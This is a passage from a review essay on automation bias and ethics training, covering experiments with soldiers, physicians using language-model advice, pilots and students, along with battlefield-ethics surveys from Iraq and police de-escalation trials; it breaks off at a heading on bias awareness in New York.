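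They limit this conclusion to simple scenes. In their 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey found that people become complacent about automation when other tasks compete for their attention. The Australian trainees watched one person at a time and had no other tasks. Several complained that the clips were too slow. An officer with dozens of targets to approve, or an air-defence operator with several tracks on the screen, has far more reason to rely on the machine instead of looking closely themselves.

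The labels were also wrong half the time, and many participants reported that they stopped trusting the AI after its first mistake. Earlier research cited by Kahn and colleagues found more automation bias with consistently accurate machines, so a real system that is right 95 times in a row is probably more dangerous on the 96th. The Australian experiment may have accidentally trained participants to ignore the labels by showing them so many errors.

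The blurred round was too small to rule out even fairly large effects. In one set of blurred clips, the estimated chance of a correct decision was 87% with a wrong label and 70% with no label, but the difference was not statistically significant. Participants thought the labels mattered more when they could not see well. They reported that a wrong label had negatively affected their decision in 45% of cases in the blurred clips, compared with 34% in the clear ones.

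Using a model, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues estimated how often trainees would decide correctly whether to shoot. In the clear clips, the estimated chance of a correct decision was about 94% when a person in military clothing produced a rifle, but only 32% when the same person produced a camera and the correct decision was to hold fire. About two-thirds of the trainees would therefore have shot the person with the camera, and in the blurred clips about 80% would have. These estimates point in the opposite direction from the researchers' suggestion that participants hesitated to shoot.

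The researchers chose a camera with an unusual shape because soldiers and AI systems both meet unfamiliar objects in real operations. A correct label should have prevented participants from misidentifying it. But the model estimated a single effect of labels for rifles and cameras together, so it could have missed a benefit that appeared only with the camera. Participants also remained very confident when they were wrong, which gave them little reason to look again.

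Of the 81 trainees, 40 had completed a university course in military ethics and 41 had not. The researchers did not compare these groups in their main statistical models. A comparison would have given some indication of whether the course made a difference, though an imperfect one, since the researchers did not decide who took it.

### Physicians with AI training

Medicine offers better evidence about experienced professionals with specific training in AI. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

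Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictional patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as conventional references. Half the physicians received unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in both groups chose to consult the AI. Three physicians scored the reasoning without knowing which group each answer came from.

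| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| Correct leading diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

These averages cover all six cases, although the AI's advice contained errors in only three. If those errors did not affect scores on the other three cases, the physicians lost about 28 points on each case with flawed advice. They had more than 12 minutes per patient, which is plenty of time by military standards, and they were free not to use the AI.

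The trial is strong evidence that automation bias can survive 20 hours of relevant training. It cannot show how much the training helped, because every participant had taken the course. The course removed half of the harm if untrained physicians would have lost 28 points overall, but none of it if they would have lost 14. To measure the course's effect, the researchers would also have needed untrained physicians in both groups.

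The trial also had no group that worked without AI, so the 14 points combine the loss of good advice with any harm from being misled. A physician who noticed the error and ignored the AI would still have been at a disadvantage compared with a colleague who received a good answer.

A study of radiologists gives a better idea of how far professional experience reduces the harm. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

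| Radiologists | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | Cost of wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 points |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 points |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 points |

All three groups were about equally accurate when the AI was right, but wrong advice reduced the accuracy of the very experienced radiologists far less. This is consistent with a protective effect, and more encouraging than the naval experiment that Heller cites, in which experienced officers were as biased as trainees. But experience differs from a course because it takes years to acquire, and less able radiologists may have left the profession in that time. Even the most experienced group got most of the mammograms wrong when the AI's advice was wrong.

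The Pakistani researchers then tried changing what physicians saw on the screen. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave six cases to 72 physicians who had AI training. The recommendations now came from ChatGPT-5.1, and three again contained errors. Half of the physicians saw only the recommendations. The others also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with a percentage and a traffic light that rated its advice on each case.

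Physicians who saw these warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The estimate is imprecise, but the random assignment makes it good evidence that the warnings helped. Both groups had AI training, so this benefit was in addition to any from the training.

Besides reminding physicians to be careful, the traffic light gave them new information about which advice was doubtful, because three other language models had produced the rating. Some physicians may have thought harder about the cases with a red light, while others may have simply deferred to it. The difference matters little when the rating is right. But if all the models make the same mistake, the light will be green and may make physicians even more likely to accept the error.

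A targeting display could use a similar warning, as long as the second assessment relied on different evidence. Several models using the same outdated database would probably make the same mistake, such as labeling a school as a barracks.

### Instruction and orders to check

Researchers have been trying to train people out of automation bias since the 1990s, mainly with simulated cockpits and control rooms. For *Automation*, a report to NASA in the late 1990s, the psychologist Linda Skitka first measured how much harm an automated aid could do. She had 80 students track a moving target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. Half of them had an aid that announced when they needed to respond. These students were told that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges were always accurate.

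The aid gave no alert for six of 100 events. Students who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 among students without it. The aid also gave six wrong directives, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them even though the gauges showed they were wrong. The aid improved overall performance by making students better at the events it caught, so an average score would have hidden how much worse it made them at the events it missed.

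Skitka's next experiment tested whether training could reduce these errors. She assigned 144 students to one of three types of instruction:

| Instruction | Wrong directives followed, out of six |
|---|---|
| They could check the aid against the gauges and map | 3.84 |
| They must check every directive | 3.31 |
| They must check, and people tend to rely too much on such aids in specific ways | 2.59 |

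Ordering people to check the machine's directives made no significant difference on its own, but explaining automation bias to them reduced the errors by about a third. This is some of the clearest evidence that training can protect judgment, because Skitka gave different people different training and these errors came only from the wrong directives. It also contradicts the claim that teaching people about their biases never helps.

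But the benefit was limited. Students who had heard the explanation still followed more than 40% of the wrong directives, and they missed just as many unannounced events as students who had not heard it. They took the test minutes after the lesson, so the experiment did not measure whether an operator would remember the explanation six months into a deployment.

Skitka also tested two safeguards that armed forces might find attractive. Half of the students saw the word "Verify" next to every directive, and some worked with a second crew member who shared responsibility for monitoring. Neither change significantly reduced the errors. A prompt that appears every time doesn't help people tell which directive to doubt, and they can soon learn to ignore it. The result for crews also suggests that a second person who signs off on a target may not have checked it.

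Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in their review that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, which affects both novices and experts, whether they work alone or in teams. That conclusion is reasonable if "prevent" means "eliminate". But the training in Skitka's study did reduce one kind of error, and even a partial reduction would be valuable in a system that produces thousands of recommendations.

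### Practice with a failing machine

People may learn more from seeing a machine fail than from hearing that it can. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested this in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008) with 24 engineering students, one of whom they later excluded. The students supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The students could check its diagnosis by opening displays of tank levels, gas flows and other readings.

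All the students were told that the aid might fail. For half of them, it also raised no alarm for two of the ten faults in training. In the test, it worked for nine faults and then missed the tenth. Of the students who had only been warned, 80% failed to notice that fault in time, compared with 18% of those who had practised with missed alarms.

The difference had disappeared by the next missed alarm, when 22% of the warned students and 18% of the others failed to notice. The warned students had apparently learned as much from one failure during the test as the others had from practice. This is a good reason to include failures in training, where an operator's first surprise does no harm. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey likewise found in *Misuse of automation* that experiencing failures strongly affected how people used an aid afterwards.

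But practice with missed alarms did not help students catch a wrong diagnosis. When the aid raised an alarm and gave a wrong diagnosis at the end of the test, 74% of all the students followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. In an earlier experiment from the same laboratory, students who had practised with wrong diagnoses checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not become more watchful when the aid was silent.

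A serious problem is that training on one kind of machine error may not prepare people for another. An air-defence crew that has practised with a system that misses aircraft may still believe a wrong label, and an officer who has practised with wrong labels may not notice that a building is missing from the map. Instructors can plant only the failures they think of, and new software may fail in ways nobody has seen. The experiments were also small and tested students within a day of the training.

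Bahner and colleagues also recorded what the students looked at before they accepted a diagnosis. Students who caught the wrong diagnosis had opened 89% of the relevant readings during the earlier faults, compared with 49% for those who followed it. Most of the students who followed it had not checked enough, but about a fifth had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. A rule that requires operators to open the original video would not help those who, like these students, accept the machine's answer after opening the evidence against it.

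### Holding people accountable

Conduct standards rely heavily on the idea that people take more care when they will have to answer for what they do. Wilkins observes in an Arizona State University thesis that little research has examined whether this works with automation. The main experiment is *Accountability and automation bias*, which Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 2000.

Researchers gave students a simulated flight task and varied what the students would have to answer for. Students who were accountable for their accuracy or their overall performance made fewer automation errors than those who were not accountable. Accountability for response speed or for keeping the joystick on target did not bring the same benefit.

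The result makes sense, because people work on whatever they expect someone to examine. Checking the gauges takes time, so students have a reason to do it if they must explain wrong answers and a reason to skip it if they must explain slow ones. The same could happen in a targeting cell. If commanders count how many targets officers process in an hour and rarely review their decisions, the officers are in practice accountable for speed, whatever judgment the written standards require.

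In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, Shah and Bliss (2017) tested how accountability affects performance on a task that resembles combat identification. They gave 52 students an automated aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among students held accountable.

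This design is unusually well suited to detecting a protective effect because it shows whether accountability reduces the harm from a worse machine. But with only 52 students, the study could easily have missed a difference among the accountable ones.

Results with professionals are less encouraging. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) put airline pilots in a simulator and told some of them they would be accountable for their performance, which made no significant difference. But pilots who said they felt accountable for how they worked with the automation checked it more and made fewer errors. More experienced pilots were more likely to miss events for which the automation gave no alert.

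Professional pilots already know they will have to answer for a crash, so another reminder may add little. The same may be true of weapons operators, who work under military law. The link between feeling personally accountable and checking more is harder to interpret, because careful pilots may be more inclined to do both. It fits the idea that a professional identity can protect judgment, but the experiment did not show that the feeling can be taught.

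None of these experiments involved real penalties. The students expected an awkward interview, while an officer could face a court martial. A severe penalty might make the officer more careful, or only more inclined to use the machine's advice as an excuse. The experiments support a narrower conclusion for conduct standards, which is that reviews should examine whether operators checked the evidence and made the right decision, and commanders should not reward speed that compromises either.

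### Choosing among the remedies

The experiments used such different tasks that their effect sizes cannot be ranked. They are more useful for showing which error each remedy reduced.

| Remedy | Where it helped | Where it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining automation bias | Students followed a third fewer wrong directives | Students missed as many unannounced events |
| Ordering people to check | | No significant effect on either error |
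| Practice with missed alarms | Far more students noticed the next missed alarm | Students followed wrong diagnoses as often |
| Accountability for accuracy or overall performance | Students made fewer errors | No significant effect on airline pilots |
| A constant "Verify" prompt | | No significant effect on either error |
| A rating of each recommendation | Physicians reasoned better when some of the advice was wrong | Not tested when the rating was also wrong |

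An air-defence crew mainly needs to notice what the machine has missed or mislabelled, so its exercises should include both failures. Officers who approve targets from a list are more exposed to wrong recommendations. They would probably benefit from an explanation of automation bias and practice with bad recommendations, but a warning that flags doubtful targets could help them decide where to spend their time. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024), which compares Airbus and Boeing cockpit designs, similarly concludes that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained pilots.

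Almost all of these remedies work by getting people to look at other evidence, which takes time. The physicians had more than 12 minutes for each patient, and the engineering students could open one reading after another before ordering a repair. An officer with 20 seconds per target might not have time to use what even the best course taught.

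## Surveys of deployed troops

Surveys of American soldiers in Iraq come closer to showing whether training improves conduct in war than experiments do, since experiments test its effects only in a laboratory or on an exercise. Most of these soldiers met civilians in streets and houses rather than on a screen, so much of their misconduct took forms that a drone crew could not commit. But they were under real pressure, and researchers surveyed one brigade before and after a course in battlefield ethics.

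### Conduct in Iraq in 2006 and 2007

The US Army began surveying the mental health of its soldiers in Iraq in 2003. In 2006 the commander of the coalition forces asked for questions about ethics as well. The survey team wrote new ones about how soldiers treated non-combatants and whether they would report a comrade who mistreated them. The surveys were anonymous. Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues (2011), in *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment*, set out the results for the first two years:

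| | 2006 (1,320 soldiers) | 2007 (2,195 soldiers) |
|---|---|---|
| Insulted or cursed non-combatants in their presence | 37% | 34% |
| Damaged or destroyed private property needlessly | 13% | 14% |
| Hit or kicked a non-combatant needlessly | 6% | 6% |
| Said members of their unit ignored the rules of engagement | 6% | 5% |
| Would report a comrade for mistreating a non-combatant | 36% | 34% |
| Would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent one | 44% | 41% |

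In both years, about 80% of the soldiers surveyed recalled being trained in the proper treatment of non-combatants, according to U.S. Army Medical Command's *Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT) V* (2008), the official report on the 2007 survey. Yet more than a quarter had faced ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond.

Soldiers rated their units' morale higher in 2007 than in 2006, but they were less willing to report a comrade for stealing from or killing a civilian. The Army's researchers were not surprised by this, because reporting a comrade goes against the bonds that form during a deployment. Those bonds also have benefits. Heavy combat was associated with a smaller rise in acute stress among soldiers who rated their unit's leadership, cohesion and readiness highly than among other soldiers.

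This kind of comparison could reveal a protective effect, but the report makes it for stress, not misconduct. The finding is also only a correlation, and soldiers under severe stress may judge their leaders more harshly.

The survey team also interviewed 53 soldiers in small groups, and many doubted that ethics classes worked. "A 30 minute class won't change my opinion," one said. Another described shouting what he thought was the word for "stop" at a man walking towards his checkpoint, and nearly shooting him for ignoring it. He later learned that the word meant "slow down". A better language class, rather than better values, would have prevented the mistake.

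Some soldiers complained that fear of an investigation made people hesitate before firing. At a checkpoint, that hesitation could get a soldier killed. The complaint also suggests that conduct standards can affect even split-second decisions. An officer who approves targets from an office can usually take an extra second safely.

### A course in the middle of a deployment

After the 2007 survey, the commanding general of an American division in Iraq ordered ethics training for everyone under him. The division's psychiatrist led a team, including a lawyer and a chaplain, that designed a 60-to-90-minute course. Soldiers had said that slide briefings did not work, so the team built the course around discussions of clips from war films.

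In a clip from *Platoon*, soldiers search a village just after a fight. The discussion of this clip covered how to cope with stress and the warning signs in a unit, such as cursing, pointless destruction and the killing of animals. A clip from *Black Hawk Down* raised the question of how to decide whether a child is a combatant. Other sessions dealt with looting, the rules of engagement and reporting violations.

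Senior leaders taught the course to the leaders directly below them, who taught their own subordinates, until it reached every soldier. Each leader had a script but was encouraged to discuss situations the unit was facing. Most soldiers therefore heard what was expected of them from the person who would give them orders on patrol.

Warner and colleagues studied one infantry brigade of about 3,500 soldiers on a 15-month deployment. The "before" group was 397 soldiers from the brigade who had answered the 2007 survey three or four months after arriving. The course took place in months seven and eight. Three to four months later, the researchers picked 500 soldiers at random, and 421 completed the survey. Both groups reported on about three months of their conduct. Because the answers were anonymous, the researchers could not follow individual soldiers from one survey to the next.

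| | Before | After | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insulted or cursed non-combatants | 29.7% | 20.7% | Yes |
| Damaged or destroyed property needlessly | 13.6% | 5.0% | Yes |
| Saw a comrade mistreat a non-combatant | 8.6% | 2.9% | Yes |
| Hit or kicked a non-combatant needlessly | 6.1% | 3.3% | No |
| Said their unit "modified" the rules of engagement | 6.6% | 4.5% | No |
| Said their unit ignored the rules of engagement | 3.3% | 2.6% | No |
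| Would report a comrade for mistreatment | 36.0% | 58.9% | Yes |
| Would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent person | 41.6% | 64.4% | Yes |
| Would allow torture to save a soldier's life | 38.8% | 27.3% | Yes |
| Met ethical situations they did not know how to handle | 30.0% | 11.2% | Yes |

These are large improvements for a course that took at most an hour and a half. Needless damage to property fell by nearly two-thirds. Hitting and kicking fell by almost half, but only 24 soldiers admitted to it before the course and 14 after, so the drop could be due to chance.

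The questions on rules of engagement relate most closely to a weapons operator's work, and they provide the least evidence of improvement. They are also poorly suited to detecting it, because few soldiers reported any violations and the questions covered the whole unit, so several soldiers could have reported the same incident.

The course may have made soldiers more willing to intervene. Before it, 34 soldiers had seen a comrade mistreat someone and 20 had stopped a comrade from doing so. Afterwards, both numbers were 12. These numbers are too small to prove much, and the published results do not show whether the same soldiers gave both answers. Even after the course, more than a third of soldiers did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent person.

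### Combat still predicted mistreatment

Soldiers who had seen more combat were still more likely to mistreat non-combatants after the course. Warner and colleagues gave each soldier a combat score from 0 to 45, based on how often they had experienced 15 kinds of event, such as an ambush or the sight of dead Americans. They counted needless damage to property and needless hitting or kicking as mistreatment. Each extra point on the combat score raised the odds of mistreatment by 7%, after adjusting for mental health, time outside the base and personal characteristics such as age and rank.

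The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not. The factor of 1.07 applies to each point of the combat score, so it compounds. Soldiers who spent 20 hours a week or less outside the base had an average score of 8.2, and those who spent more time outside averaged 19.1. That difference of 10.9 points is associated with roughly double the odds of mistreating someone, because 1.07 to the power of 10.9 is about 2.1. If 5% of the less exposed soldiers mistreated someone, about 10% of the more exposed soldiers would.

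This estimate comes only from the survey after the course. The paper gives no matching figure from before it, so nobody can tell from these results whether the course made soldiers' conduct less dependent on how much combat they had seen. All three of these hypothetical cases are compatible with the improvements in the brigade:

| Factor per combat point before the course | Effect of 10.9 points on the odds before | Effect after | What the course did to combat's influence on the odds |
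|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | × 1.5 | × 2.1 | Strengthened it |
| 1.07 | × 2.1 | × 2.1 | Left it unchanged |
| 1.10 | × 2.8 | × 2.1 | Weakened it |

Even in the middle case, the course would have had some practical value under pressure. Suppose it cut mistreatment among less exposed soldiers from 10% to 5%. If combat doubled the odds of mistreatment, it would add about five offenders per 100 soldiers after the course, compared with about eight before it. Combat's absolute effect would be smaller although its proportional effect had not changed, so a proper comparison would have to report both.

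Earlier results cannot fill the gap. After the 2006 survey, the acting Army surgeon general told reporters that soldiers with high levels of anger, heavy combat experience or symptoms of mental illness were nearly twice as likely to mistreat non-combatants, according to *U.S. Marines unlikely to report civilian abuse* (2007). This resembles the doubling found after the course, but it compares broad groups of soldiers from across Iraq, not soldiers at different points on the same combat score in the same brigade.

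The 1.07 is a rough estimate because only 28 soldiers in the later survey reported any mistreatment, which is very few for a model that adjusts for eight other factors. The combat score also partly measures opportunity. One of its 15 events is searching homes and buildings, which gives even a calm soldier more chances to break things in them.

Anger may explain part of the link between combat and misconduct. In the brigade, post-traumatic stress disorder did not predict mistreatment after the researchers accounted for combat. Wilk, Bliese and colleagues (2013), in *Unethical battlefield conduct reported by soldiers serving in the Iraq War*, similarly found that aggression had a much stronger link to unethical conduct than the disorder did. Fighting and witnessing atrocities also had stronger links to it than the disorder did.

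A calm discussion may not prepare soldiers for that state of mind. Messervey, Peach and colleagues note in *Training for Heat-of-the-Moment Thinking* (2023) that military ethics training usually takes place in classrooms and tries to improve deliberate reasoning. Under stress, people rely more on automatic responses, and anger or disgust can make them more likely to behave unethically. A drone crew faces fewer of the dangers that enrage infantry soldiers, so the link between combat and misconduct in this brigade is a poor guide to how a drone crew would respond to a deadline or a machine's recommendation.

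### Other explanations for the improvement

The study had no control group, because the general wanted every brigade in his division to take the course. Anything else that changed between the summer of 2007 and the spring of 2008 could therefore have improved the soldiers' conduct.

One likely explanation is a decline in the fighting. Warner and colleagues argue that soldiers in the later survey had seen more combat, which should have made their conduct worse. But the combat questions covered the whole deployment up to that point. About 50% of soldiers had come under attack or ambush in the first three or four months, and more than half a year later the figure was only 51%. The same soldiers may have come under attack repeatedly, but the brigade seems to have faced less fighting as the deployment went on. In the U.S. Army Medical Command's interviews in late 2007, soldiers in every group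 agreed that security was improving.

The conduct questions in the later survey covered only the most recent three months. If there was less fighting in those months than at the start of the deployment, misconduct might have fallen even if the troops had taken no course.

Warner and colleagues also reply that soldiers do not behave better simply because they have been in Iraq longer. They cite an analysis of the full 2007 survey, which linked more time there to more misconduct and less willingness to report it. In the Army's own report, however, misconduct rose until about the ninth month and then declined, and combat exposure did not explain the decline. The brigade's second survey took place during the period of decline.

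This pattern weakens their reply, but it does not account for the brigade's results. The 2007 survey asked soldiers about their whole deployment up to that point, so a soldier who had kicked someone in month five should still have reported it in month twelve. The decline probably reflects differences between units, or less candid answers from soldiers about to go home.

Candour is a problem for the brigade's surveys too, because both relied on soldiers to report their own misconduct. The course also taught soldiers which answers their leaders wanted. During it, leaders presented the results of the earlier Army surveys, including how few soldiers were willing to report a comrade. A few months later, the researchers asked the same questions again.

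Warner and colleagues reply that the surveys were anonymous, that soldiers sealed them in envelopes and put them in a locked box, and that at least three months had passed since the course. They add that the earlier group had the same protections. These are good reasons to think that soldiers did not lie out of fear. But people also give approved answers because they want to think well of themselves, and only the later group had recently heard from their leaders what those answers were.

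The answers about willingness to report are the least reliable, because soldiers can say they would report a comrade without having to do it. The fall in reported mistreatment by other soldiers is stronger evidence, since witnesses have less to be ashamed of, though loyalty could still keep some of them quiet. The wording of the questions may have hidden part of the improvement. Soldiers reported only damage they considered unnecessary, and a successful course should have led them to consider more of the damage they caused unnecessary.

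The course probably did some good, but the surveys cannot separate its effect from the effects of less fighting and of soldiers having learned which answers were expected. The general could have made the study much more informative by training half of the companies a few months before the rest.

Warner, the study's lead author, attributes the benefit mainly to soldiers hearing the message from their own leaders (*Engaged Leadership*, 2011). This is plausible, since a sergeant who will be on the next patrol has more influence than a visiting lawyer. But the study did not test the same course with outside instructors. If Warner is right, the course could fail in the units that need it most, where leaders tolerate abuse.

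Researchers have done little to follow up these results. In August 2026 Thompson and colleagues still described the effect of scenario-based training on ethical decisions as under-researched and named the Iraq study as a notable exception. The best evidence from a war zone that ethics training improves conduct is therefore almost two decades old and comes from a single brigade.

### Law, values and loyalty

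Two studies by the International Committee of the Red Cross of what restrains fighters point towards different kinds of training. *The Roots of Behaviour in War* (2004), by Daniel Muñoz-Rojas and Jean-Jacques Frésard, found that fighters often accept humanitarian rules in principle but break them under the influence of their group, their orders and moral disengagement. It recommended clear orders and effective penalties over trying to persuade fighters to adopt better values. *The Roots of Restraint in War* (2018) gave values a larger role, concluding that teaching the law works better when combined with the values behind it, and that restraint lasts longer when fighters see it as part of their identity.

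The two positions are compatible, because an army can punish violations and also teach soldiers to be ashamed of them. For weapons operators, the earlier study's emphasis on orders and penalties has a practical advantage, because a force cannot easily check whether an operator has acquired the right identity. Neither study measured how much a particular kind of training reduced the effect of a particular pressure.

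The political scientist Andrew Bell has tried to measure how training shapes officers' commitment to restraint. According to the ICRC's *Can IHL training influence military conduct in war* (2024), his research compares the US Army's routes for training officers. The four-year academy at West Point counts as high-intensity training in the law of armed conflict because it devotes many hours to the subject. The Reserve Officers' Training Corps, a part-time programme at civilian universities, counts as low-intensity. Bell also examines whether units show more restraint when their commanders emphasise ethics, which is the idea behind the course in Iraq.

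West Point cadets may have differed from the comparison group before any training, as the groups in the aircraft-recognition experiment may have. They also spend four years under military discipline. Inkstick's *How to Train Your Dragon Part I* points out that the socialisation Bell studies includes career rewards and punishments as well as lessons. A difference between the routes could therefore come from the students, the lessons or the incentives. Even officers who have adopted a norm of restraint may abandon it under pressure.

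Training can also strengthen a loyalty that competes with restraint. The United States teaches foreign soldiers both to respect human rights and to obey civilian authorities. In *Soldiers' Dilemma*, Joyce (2022) ran a survey experiment with the Armed Forces of Liberia on conflicts between these two norms. Soldiers put loyalty to their unit, the military and shared goals ahead of both, most strongly among those with more American training.

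If the training caused that difference, it made soldiers' judgment worse in the situations where they most needed guidance. But soldiers were not randomly assigned different amounts of training. The army may have sent its most loyal soldiers on American courses, and soldiers' survey answers may not match their conduct. The result still counts against the assumption that more training always means more restraint.

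*Soldiers of Character* (Arthur, Walker and Thoma, 2018) raises the question of whether the benefits of officer training last. In the study, 242 junior officers from 12 branches of the British Army considered four military dilemmas and judged possible actions and the reasons for them. The researchers recruited roughly equal numbers of cadets at the Royal Military Academy Sandhurst, officers with up to five years' experience and officers with six to ten.

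The officers' values matched the Army's official ones well. But infantry and artillery officers, unlike those in other branches, scored lowest just after Sandhurst. Arthur and colleagues suggest that officers' early experience may affect how they apply the Army's values. Regimental life could have weakened some of what these officers had learned, which would be a failure of transfer. However, the study compared different people at each stage instead of following the same ones. The infantry and artillery may also attract a different kind of officer, and the test was new and needed further validation.

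The officers were better at identifying the worst actions than the best ones, and slightly better at choosing suitable actions than at choosing the reasons for them. They did well on dilemmas about violence towards prisoners and about covering up soldiers' failings, where the rules are fairly clear. They did less well when they had to balance compassion for others against the mission, a problem much closer to the one an officer faces when civilians are near a target.

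## Field trials of judgment training for police officers

Police officers carry weapons and make quick decisions about strangers. They also use force often enough, and record it thoroughly enough, for researchers to measure how their conduct changes after a course. Several American police departments have randomly chosen which officers took a course, or when they took it. Few if any military studies have done the same. The course in Iraq, for example, had no control group.

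The evidence on police training is fairly recent, and much of it concerns de-escalation, which means defusing a confrontation so that officers need less force or none. *Reassessing Police De-escalation Training* (Engel and Cherkauskas, 2026) cites a 2020 review that found 64 evaluations of such training, mostly in nursing and psychiatry, and none in policing. By 2021, 77 of the 100 largest American cities already required their officers to de-escalate when possible.

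### Looking for other explanations in Chicago

The trial most relevant to judgment under pressure took place in Chicago. *A Cognitive View of Policing* (Dube, MacArthur and Shah, 2023) starts from the premise that stress, emotion and haste lead officers to settle on their first interpretation of a scene. For example, an officer who sees something glint in a shouting man's hand may assume it is a gun and never consider that it could be a phone.

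Their course took 16 hours, in four sessions that were usually several weeks apart. Officers learned to notice their own stress and practised breathing exercises while listening to recordings of chaotic radio calls. They then practised thinking of more than one explanation for what they saw and more than one way to respond. In an exercise called the camera view, they described only what a camera would record, such as a man reaching into his pocket, not what they assumed he intended. They also worked through about 12 simulator scenarios, and after each one instructors asked what else could have been going on. About 60% of the scenarios were threatening, so the practice did not simply teach officers that strangers are harmless.

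The sample was 2,070 officers, nearly a fifth of the active force. Within each unit and shift, the researchers randomly assigned about half to the course, while the others took different police courses. Trained and untrained officers therefore worked in the same places at the same time. Some worked together, so untrained officers may have picked up habits from trained colleagues, which would make the course look less effective than it was.

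About four months later, officers watched a clip in which a driver stopped by police jumps out and runs to open a rear door. Small details showed that a hospital was nearby. Among untrained officers, 58% suggested that the driver might need help, and the course raised this share by about 6 percentage points. In another test, trained officers recalled more evidence against their own conclusion, yet reached that conclusion slightly faster. In the simulator, they were more likely to shoot people who posed a direct threat and no more likely to shoot anyone else, though extra practice on the simulator may explain part of this.

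Police records covered the same four months:

| | Untrained officers | Effect of the course | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses of non-lethal force per 1,000 officers a month | 38.1 | −8.9 (23%) | 0.051 |
| Discretionary arrests per 1,000 officers a month | 36.8 | −8.5 (23%) | 0.048 |
| Days off for injury per officer a month | 1.18 | −0.57 (49%) | 0.001 |

Discretionary arrests were those for offences such as disorderly conduct or disobeying an officer, where irritation often plays a part. Trained officers were as active overall as the others. The sample had only 20 incidents of lethal force in a year, too few to show any effect.

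The benefits seem to have faded. In months five to eight, trained officers used force about as often as untrained ones. They still made fewer discretionary arrests in that period, but not in months nine to twelve. The estimates are too imprecise to show when either effect ended.

The results may also be too imprecise to show that the course reduced force at all. Simonsohn (2025), in *Arresting Flexibility*, a post on a blog about research methods, counted 10 primary outcomes and at least 33 secondary ones in the researchers' plan. The plan allowed several definitions of force and any period up to a year. Over the full 12 months, the effect on the same measure of force had a p-value of 0.152. With so many defensible choices, one result can easily come out near 0.05 by chance. The injury result, the strongest of the three, was not in the plan. Dube and colleagues replied that they chose four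 months to match the date of the in-person tests and left out lethal force because it was so rare. These reasons are sensible, but the plan did not commit them to either choice. The course is promising, but its true effect on force could range from none to a reduction of nearly half.

The trial also cannot directly show a protective effect, because nobody varied the pressure on the officers. If the course protects judgment from anger, it should prevent a larger share of the arrests officers make in anger than of other arrests. Discretionary arrests fell by 23% and all other arrests by about 9%, which is consistent with that prediction. But the 95% confidence interval for the 23% fall runs from almost zero to 46%, so the two effects could easily be the same size.

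### De-escalation in Louisville and Indianapolis

In 2019, 1,049 police officers in Louisville, Kentucky, took ICAT, a two-day course on dealing with people in crisis who do not have a gun. Officers learn to talk to them, keep their distance and take a "tactical pause" when it is safe, and they practise in staged scenarios. The officers took the course in random order, and those still waiting served as the comparison group, a design called a stepped-wedge trial. According to CrimeSolutions' *Integrating Communications, Assessment, and Tactics (ICAT) De-Escalation Training*, a US Justice Department profile of the study, the course reduced the use of force by 28%, injuries to citizens by 26% and injuries to officers by 36%.

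Force fell more than in Chicago, but the study design was weaker. The researchers sorted nine police divisions into three groups and randomised only the order in which the groups were trained. A new commander or a local crime wave in one group could therefore distort the result, whereas in Chicago it would have affected trained and untrained officers alike.

Staggered trials are also easy to analyse wrongly. An earlier Chicago study of training in respectful, neutral treatment of the public reported large falls in complaints and use of force. *Efficient Estimation for Staggered Rollout Designs* (2021) reports that the original analysis did not account for differences in the sizes of the groups trained each month. After correction, the effect on complaints was no longer statistically significant and the effect on use of force was borderline.

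*Evaluation of Integrating Communications, Assessment, and Tactics (ICAT) Training* (Engel, Corsaro and colleagues, 2025) repeated the study with 1,563 officers in Indianapolis. The number of people against whom officers used force fell by 19.6% over about a year, and the number injured fell by 25.2%. Injuries to officers did not change significantly.

Arrests also fell by 15.3%, which gave officers fewer occasions to use force. If arrests fell for reasons unrelated to the course, the course may have reduced force by as little as 5.0%. But officers who learn to calm people down may also arrest fewer of them, so the course may have caused part of the fall in arrests. The researchers reported that the reduction in force lasted 18 months. By May 2023, however, every district had taken the course, so there were no untrained officers left for comparison.

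The course's effect on officers' opinions did not last as long as its effect on their conduct. Just after the course, 69% of officers called it useful. Four months later the figure was 54%, and many of the officers' attitudes toward the public and the use of force had returned to where they started. Anyone judging the course only by a follow-up survey would have concluded that most of its effect was gone.

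### Bias awareness in New York

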